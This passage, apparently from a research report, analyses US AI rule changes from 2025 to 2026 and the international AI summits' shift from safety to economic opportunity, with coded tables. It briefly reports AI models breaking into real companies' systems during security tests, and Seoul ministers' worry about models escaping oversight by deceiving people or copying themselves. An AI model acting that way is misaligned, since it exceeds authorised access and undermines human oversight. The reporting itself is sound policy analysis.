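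Still, the evidence doesn't establish that games produce more reversals. The clearest rollbacks in Intelligence Rising are broken international agreements. Most of the written sets were coded for domestic or EU rules, and few contained an AI treaty that could have collapsed, so a comparison would set broken treaties against repealed laws. Treaties may also be especially fragile in a game, because the players who signed them are in the same room with competing goals, and there are no civil servants or courts to keep them in force when a player loses interest.

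Agreements in games don't always fail. In 2020 Avin and colleagues reported that alliances between governments, and between governments and companies, "can prove stable". Cooperation was easier when it began early or when players recognised a common threat. Kokotajlo's year-by-year forecast contains no weakened AI law, which suggests that moving a scenario forward in time isn't enough to produce one. But he wrote it without opposing players who could break agreements or dice rolls that could decide who became president.

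A fair test would give similar groups the same starting rules and have some write scenarios while others play games. Coders would then count the rollbacks without knowing which format had produced each story. The test would need more than a handful of groups. If three of ten games contained a repeal and none of ten written scenarios did, the difference could be due to chance. Even if the format made no difference, all three repeals would fall among the games about one time in ten (120/1,140).

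## What happened to US AI rules from January 2025

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the US government repealed some AI rules, rewrote others and added a few, while California and New York passed the kind of AI laws the White House opposed. A coder can treat these two years like a very detailed scenario, with one list of rules for the federal government, starting with Biden's, and another for the states.

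### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 ran to 110 pages, the longest in American history, according to Kerry's assessment for the Brookings Institution, *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered on its promises?* Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, and only a few pages put duties on private companies.

The main duty was reporting, which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require of any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security. The company had to disclose its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), how it guarded against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

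The text in the Federal Register applied this duty to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, until Commerce set its own thresholds. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

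Much of this had happened by the order's first anniversary, six days before the 2024 election. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reports that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks, all on schedule. This was the administration's own assessment, but many of the tasks it describes are specific. Developers had reported their safety tests, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The new US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with two leading developers to test models before release. The health department had finalised transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health software, and the consumer finance regulator had approved a rule on algorithms that value homes.

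Kerry thought the most consequential product was perhaps the guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to agencies that use AI. OMB required them to test and monitor any system that could affect people's rights or safety.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, proposed a lasting version of the reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered BIS's questions, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. BIS had not finalised the rule when Biden left office, so the coder lists the reporting duty in the order but not the quarterly version.

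### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. It is one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the introduction, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but didn't mention AI.

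The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. This is a clear rollback under the coding procedure, because developers had already been sending reports and were no longer under an order to do so.

Several other measures survived that day. Regulations that agencies had already finalised, such as the one on health software, stayed in force until somebody changed them separately, as did OMB's guidance. Biden had used the order to amend a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency "remains in effect". Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which served as the Safety Institute's formal charter, became part of a review of all his security memoranda. Commerce had relied on the Defense Production Act to demand the reports, and that statute was still law, so a later president could probably demand them again without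 asking Congress. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a law firm's note from 22 January, therefore discussed how the new administration would handle each of the projects Biden had started.

Trump answered part of that question the next day with an order printed in the Federal Register (2025) as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. This time he gave his reasons, saying that some existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The government's new aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security.

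Three White House advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of this aim. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and where that took time, they were to grant every exemption the rules allowed. The order was therefore a standing instruction to look for more rollbacks. It also changed the purpose of federal AI policy as a whole, partly returning to Trump's earlier purpose, since he had used the language of reducing barriers in 2019.

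### Agencies kept most of their safeguards

The January order gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance to agencies. OMB took about two weeks longer, and on 7 April it released two memoranda that rescinded and replaced the earlier pair, as ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI* (2025) reports. The White House presented the change as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

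The new OMB memoranda rescinded the old ones but kept most of their requirements, so a coder who relied on the word "rescinded" alone would mistakenly record another rollback. OMB still told agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", a single category that replaced Biden's separate ones for systems affecting rights and systems affecting safety. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists some of these practices. Agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by a decision, and stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. They can waive the practices but must justify each waiver and report it publicly. They must also publish an inventory of their AI systems every year.

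Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* presents the memos as a sign of continuity with Biden-era policy. OMB kept the council of chief AI officers and the governance boards that Biden's OMB had set up, and it told agencies that still had no chief AI officer to name one within 60 days.

This change is best classed as level, though merging the categories may have loosened some procedures. The memoranda cover only the government's own AI and didn't restore any of Commerce's earlier collection of information from developers.

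### A chip rule that nobody had to obey

On 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers for the export of advanced AI chips. Most countries were in the second tier and could buy chips up to a cap, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy none. The rule was also the first to restrict exports of the weights of very large models.

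Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The same day it issued warnings about Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese companies train models on American chips, so it did not present the decision as a softer line on China.

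The government withdrew the rule before anyone had to comply, at first only by ending enforcement. This still counts as a rollback under the coding procedure. The rule scores 1 for four months and 0 afterwards, so a coder who compared only December 2024 with June 2025 would miss the rollback.

A replacement took much longer than BIS had implied. In late February 2026 Commerce sent other agencies a draft that tied licences to a buyer's planned computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. Despite the headline, this was not a rollback, because the new rule had never been issued.

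BIS acted in November 2026, eighteen months after its announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the rule of 19 November formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The rule also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempted some American-owned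 customers.

BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop people getting round existing restrictions. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster argues that BIS has been expanding chip controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right for chips, but it isn't true of model weights, where Biden's control ended and the new rule did not replace it.

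### A safety institute without "safety" in its name

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his claim that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

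CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The old institute had also tested models by agreement with their developers. Lutnick therefore didn't remove any power to compel anyone, so a coder shouldn't record the change as a rollback.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The two readings are compatible, since MacKenzie describes the work and Carvao the reasons for it. Under the procedure, continuing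 the same work for different reasons counts as a change of purpose. American delegates made a similar change at the international AI summits.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested in January, came out on 23 July 2025. It called for agencies to remove rules that slow AI down and to consider a state's AI regulation when awarding AI-related funding. It also gave CAISI work similar to the old institute's, such as evaluating the most capable models for national security risks. The plan didn't repeal any rules by itself, so it changes no scores, but it made the January aims more concrete. Commerce filed its abandoned chip draft under the heading "AI Action Plan Implementation".

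### States wrote laws and Washington tried to stop them

While federal duties on developers were disappearing, Congress considered stopping the states from imposing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Its removal isn't a tightening either, because the ban never became law and the states were as free to regulate as before.

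California used that freedom first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and applies from January 2027.

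Between the two signatures, on 11 December 2025, Trump tried another route by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *Executive Order 14148*, the law firm Taft's guide to Trump's orders, says the order targeted what the administration saw as "burdensome and fragmented state AI regulation". Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The administration argued that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules and that small ones can't afford to.

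That argument has some force, but it supports a single national standard, and there was no federal law on frontier AI to replace California's. The order's critics also doubt that a president can remove state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move to override them since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Only Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law, though courts can strike down state laws and agencies can sometimes override them using powers granted by Congress. By October 2026, Colorado's AI law had become the test case in court, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports.

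Congress has come closest with a draft federal AI framework, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026. It would override state AI laws for three years, rather than the ten the House had wanted. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. If Congress had passed it, a coder would have had to record a rollback in the state row and probably a rise in the federal one.

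It had not passed by early December 2026. Democrats had done well in the November midterm elections, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the mixture of state laws to continue, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. The state laws have so far outlasted a bill, an executive order and a draft. States can also loosen their own rules, as Colorado's legislators did in August 2025 when they postponed their law from February to June 2026.

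### A voluntary framework and a summer of break-ins

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before they release it. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, treated this as a major change of direction. It was certainly a change of emphasis, because the administration had earlier revoked the duty to report safety tests and now wanted to examine the models itself.

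But the framework is voluntary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the coder records it as a commitment. It goes further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because it provides for the government to have 30 days with a model, but it is much weaker in that developers can refuse.

The government had an obvious occasion to make it compulsory that summer. Anthropic disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Yet by early December the federal government appears to have imposed no binding duty on AI developers in response. The June order came before the disclosures, and the November chip rule dealt with a different scandal. According to Addicting Info,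 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October. An agency may have issued a narrower instruction that attracted little notice, but a general duty to report such incidents would have been hard to miss.

Asked in September about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Prosecutors can act after someone has broken a law, but they can't require a company to show that a model is safe before release. Biden's reporting duty had begun to fill that gap, and California's law partly fills it now.

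### What the United States and China agreed

Trump made that remark around his meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September 2026. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Accounts differ on how firm the channel was. Mills describes an agreement to discuss a way of notifying each other, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

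CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". BIS used the new term in November when it announced its restrictions on remote access to "super intelligence (SI) chips".

Those restrictions came out just before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, where the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge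 of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Trump still rejected global AI rules at the time of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A coder would count these as new commitments by the federal government, though so far they are very limited and impose nothing on developers in either country. Still, the president's stated aim in January 2025 was dominance, and by the end of 2026 he was discussing guardrails with his country's main competitor.

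### Rollback, transfer or swing

| Date | Change | Class |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and with it the developers' reporting duty | Rollback |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces its guidance on agencies' own AI | Level, with some loosening |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Rollback |
| June 2025 | Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | Change of purpose |
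| July 2025 | The White House publishes its action plan | Change of purpose; no rule changes |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York adopt frontier AI laws | Rising (states) |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a campaign against state AI laws | No state rule falls as a direct result |
| June 2026 | Trump asks developers for access before release | New voluntary framework |
| September and November 2026 | The US and China agree on talks, an incident channel and guardrails | New commitments |
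| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and removes most of the Diffusion Rule | Rising for chips; confirms the rollback of May 2025 |

The binding rules can also go into the stringency formula. The table below leaves out chip controls that were in force throughout and weights every rule equally, which overstates the importance of minor rules.

| Rule | 1 Jan 2025 | 16 Jan 2025 | 1 June 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 |
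|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report training and safety tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agencies apply safeguards to their own AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Licences for remote access to chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Federal s(t) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| California and New York frontier laws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The federal total is 2 in both the first and last columns, but the rules changed in between. The government adopted and then dropped the Diffusion Rule, and it ended Biden's reporting duty, which had required American companies to tell it what they were building. It later added licences, which bring the total back to 2 but serve a different purpose, keeping American chips away from Chinese companies.

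The states now collect some of the information that Commerce used to receive about models above the same threshold. Calling this a transfer between levels of government would misrepresent federal intentions, because the federal government stopped collecting the information and then spent a year trying to stop California from doing so. The states have also taken over only part of the work, since neither California's law nor New York's makes companies report their computing clusters to the federal government. The two states have about 17 per cent of Americans between them, but their laws have a wider effect than that share suggests, because a developer that writes a safety framework for a model in California has usually written it for the model that everyone else uses.

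There is a good case that the swing toward weaker rules has partly reversed for chips, where controls are now tighter than in mid-2025, and a fair case that it has in the administration's attitude to the most capable models. The case is weak for the legal requirements on the companies that build those models, because the federal rollback of January 2025 was still in force in December 2026. A developer can now decline to show the government its next model without breaking any federal rule, whereas in 2024 it would have broken one by withholding its red-team results from the Commerce Department.

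## How the AI summits moved from safety to economic opportunity

The hosts of the international AI summits dropped the word "safety" from the event's name before American officials dropped it from their AI institute's name in June 2025. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, then the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Between the first summit and the fourth, the number of governments and organisations behind the main declaration more than tripled, and the words "safety" and "risk" disappeared from it.

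### From Bletchley to Geneva

The British government called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. On the second day, the leaders of ten of these countries and the EU discussed safety testing with AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

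The same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) six months later. They now had three "inter-related goals" instead of one: safety, innovation and inclusivity. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) published alongside the declaration. China signed neither document. But sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI was one of them. The companies promised to write and follow safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their most advanced systems tolerable.

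France organised its summit around five themes. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), they were trust in AI, its governance worldwide, its effect on jobs, its use in the public interest, and innovation and culture. Governments signed a "statement" this time, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. (Some accounts give 57 countries. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the French president's press version, has Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.)

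The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and many observers thought the Americans disliked the statement's language on diversity. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also agreed to the Bletchley text but are missing from the Paris one.

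The new initiative that companies joined in Paris was about the environment. France's ecology ministry counted 37 technology companies among the initiative's 91 partners in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

India arranged its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, from 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The US, the UK, China and Russia endorsed it. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), AI companies also made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The name used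 at the Seoul summit had "Safety" in place of "Impact".

The summits also changed in size and format. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) puts attendance at 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. These figures are hardly comparable, because the New Delhi summit was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

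Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the government's two priorities are using AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying them out, and expects to spend about six million francs. Federal councillor Albert Rösti also wants to discuss how developing countries can take part in AI (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The Swiss plan emphasizes trust about as much as innovation, and more than the New Delhi summit did, but the word "safety" has not returned to the summit's title.

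### Counting the words

The word counts below show how far the language of the four declarations moved. They cover each declaration's main text, including headings but not the title or list of signatories. For Seoul, they use the leaders' declaration. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", but "safeguards" doesn't count as "safe". A hyphen stands for any ending, so "access-" covers "accessible" and "accessibility".

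| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 796 | 915 |
| safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Safety terms per 1,000 words** | 29 | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| innovat- | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| growth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| access- | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **Opportunity terms per 1,000 words** | 4 | 7 | 6 | 16 |

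The safety terms fell most steeply between the Seoul and Paris summits, but the opportunity terms didn't rise until the New Delhi summit a year later, when they more than doubled. Over half of the opportunity terms used in New Delhi were about access.

The Paris statement puts little emphasis on economic growth. It uses "sustainable" six times, as often as "safe" and "safety" combined, and covers jobs, energy and digital divides. Economic opportunity came up mostly in the speeches. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund.

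The result for Seoul depends on which text is counted. The ministers' statement, which is much longer than the leaders' declaration, uses the safety terms 48 times, at close to the Bletchley rate. On that evidence, safety had not become less prominent by May 2024, and the leaders' declaration makes the decline look more gradual than it was.

Three of the 15 opportunity terms counted for New Delhi are in headings such as "Access for Social Empowerment". Leaving them out would lower the rate slightly, from 16 to 13.

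A more serious objection is that governments may have kept the idea of safety and changed the word. The New Delhi text has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI" and uses "secure" or "security" four times. Brookings cites a sentence from this section as evidence that safety still played a part. But four mentions don't make up for the 33 safety terms in the Bletchley declaration, and the section is vague. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported a "cautious tone" on dangers from misinformation to new pathogens, yet the New Delhi declaration doesn't name any of them. The signatories wrote only that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

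Counting words also gives a polite mention of safety the same weight as a promise. Two of the six safety words in the Paris statement are in a sentence thanking the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work.

### What became of the earlier promises

The Seoul ministers made the most specific promise in any of these texts. They said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and wanted proposals before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as an agreement to set "red lines".

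Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one mentions thresholds. Some governments and companies may have kept working on them, but no summit declaration reported the results. The plan had only been an "ambition" with a deadline. The deadline passed, but no minister withdrew the plan, so it is hard to call this a rollback.

The signatories in Paris wrote that they "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. In an article that eTrade for all republished, Jovan Kurbalija says that in diplomatic language this verb "falls just short of ignoring". But the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb for the companies' commitments when those were new, so it isn't always dismissive.

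Governments kept some other promises. The Seoul ministers had asked for a final scientific report on advanced AI before the Paris summit, and more than 90 experts delivered the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that January. But the summit's organisers held the discussion of it in "a back room", according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Presentations on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city.

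The Seoul leaders had also wanted a network of safety institutes. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada set up institutes afterwards. The US announced the network in autumn 2024. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that several institutes were still testing models together in August 2025.

By then the British institute had changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". It had also announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the government had said in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. A coder should record this under non-binding promises, as a small rollback of one government's commitment rather than of one made at the summits.

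The Paris signatories also repeated a promise from the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The first one took place in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the Paris summit, had called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). She also wanted a €500 million fund for public interest AI, and evidently saw no conflict between wider access and stricter rules. The summit's final statement includes a public interest platform but no World AI Organization.

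### A retreat from safety or a wider agenda

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kraus both see a retreat from safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that at the Paris summit, discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Kraus finds the same trend outside the summits. For example, the G7 group of rich democracies didn't use the word "safety" in its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity.

The declarations support them on the direction of change. "Excised" is accurate for the New Delhi text but too strong for the Paris one, in which the signatories still wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

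Trump explains only part of this shift. Kraus points out that France began planning its summit before Trump won the 2024 election, and that in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models. French officials wanted to protect start-ups such as Mistral. The Seoul leaders had also made innovation a goal of the series while Biden was still president.

Others welcomed the change. Kurbalija called it "not a step back but a leap forward", away from speculative long-term dangers and towards jobs, innovation and the public good. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also thought it right to move on from existential threats, though he regretted that the US and UK didn't sign. After New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) stressed that the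 group of participants had "expanded and diversified".

The lists of signatories support this. Three African countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text mentions access eight times, which also fits a group with more members that lack computing power and skilled staff.

"Widening" describes the Seoul agenda well, the Paris agenda only partly and the New Delhi agenda poorly, because by New Delhi access had replaced safety. The earlier texts covered both. At Bletchley, governments wrote about the digital divide and about helping developing countries build AI capacity in the same text as their 33 safety terms. The Seoul ministers gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a section each.

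The size of the group may partly explain the omission, but it can't be the whole explanation. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) argues that broad participation usually means diluted language. This is surely part of the reason the New Delhi text is so cautious, using the word "voluntary" ten times when the Bletchley Declaration didn't use it at all. But in 2024 the UN General Assembly, with 193 members, adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. And 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi text, so newcomers did not outvote the founders.

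Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The US did refuse the Paris statement, which contained seven safety terms, and endorse the New Delhi one, which contained none. But the Paris statement also referred to the UN, human rights and gender equality, which the New Delhi statement does not mention, so the US may have objected more to those references. The British endorsement is harder to understand, because if Britain found the Paris statement too thin on national security, the New Delhi one was hardly better.

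Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed, but he advised against trying to bring Bletchley's goals back at the Indian summit. He expected a meeting that covered extreme risks, growth and inclusion together to produce weak results on each, and preferred separate safety talks among the countries with the most advanced AI. If governments follow that advice, they could do serious work on safety elsewhere even if a summit declaration omits the word.

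### Why this is a change of purpose

The summits never produced a binding rule that a government could roll back. No government has withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024. The unfinished work on thresholds is the closest the summits came to a rollback, but governments let that plan lapse without deciding to drop it.

The summit series is a much clearer case of a change of purpose. Governments met in 2023 to understand and reduce the dangers of the most advanced models, and in 2026 to spread the use of AI and share its benefits. The number of governments attending rose with each summit after Seoul.

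A scale that runs from low to high cooperation can't show this shift from safety to economic opportunity, because the score would be the same whether countries met to prevent a catastrophe or to promote economic growth. In the British scenarios' version, countries at the high end share resources and align their regulations. On that scale, the summits' score would probably rise between 2023 and 2026, because the number of signatories grew from 29 to 92, the United States came back after refusing to sign in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration has a section on sharing AI resources.

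## How the scenarios' storylines compare with events

Scenario writers can respond to comparisons with later events by saying that they never claimed the events would happen. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* quotes Herman Kahn, one of the RAND researchers who brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1960s. Kahn wrote in 1979 that they chose the word to "deglamorize the concept". To him, a scenario was a "more or less imaginative sequence of events", and nobody had to presume it was meant seriously.

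The point that scenarios are not predictions is a good defence of a single scenario. Nobody can fault GO-Science for including a future in which AI disappoints just because AI did not disappoint. It is a weaker defence of a set, because publishing five futures out of a possible 32 implies that planners can manage with those five. If something important happens that none of the five covers, the planners are unprepared, whether or not anyone called the set a prediction.

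Climate modellers rule out some scenarios. *Historical Vetting*, a list of criteria from the IAMC, a consortium of modellers, compares each scenario with real data for the years that have passed. A scenario that doesn't match "is or has become impossible", often because it is old. The possible results are consistent, inconsistent and "insufficient reporting", which means the scenario gives no figure for the variable. On AI rules, 12 of the 15 scenarios coded so far would get "insufficient reporting".

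Energy research offers a closer model. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed twelve British exercises published between 1978 and 2002. They asked whether each set had captured the scale of the uncertainty, and whether someone writing scenarios for the same years today would vary the same factors. They did not ask which scenario had come true. More recently, the Tyndall Centre (2026), a British centre that studies climate change, reports on a February 2026 workshop where ten experts looked back at past energy scenarios.

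### Four tests

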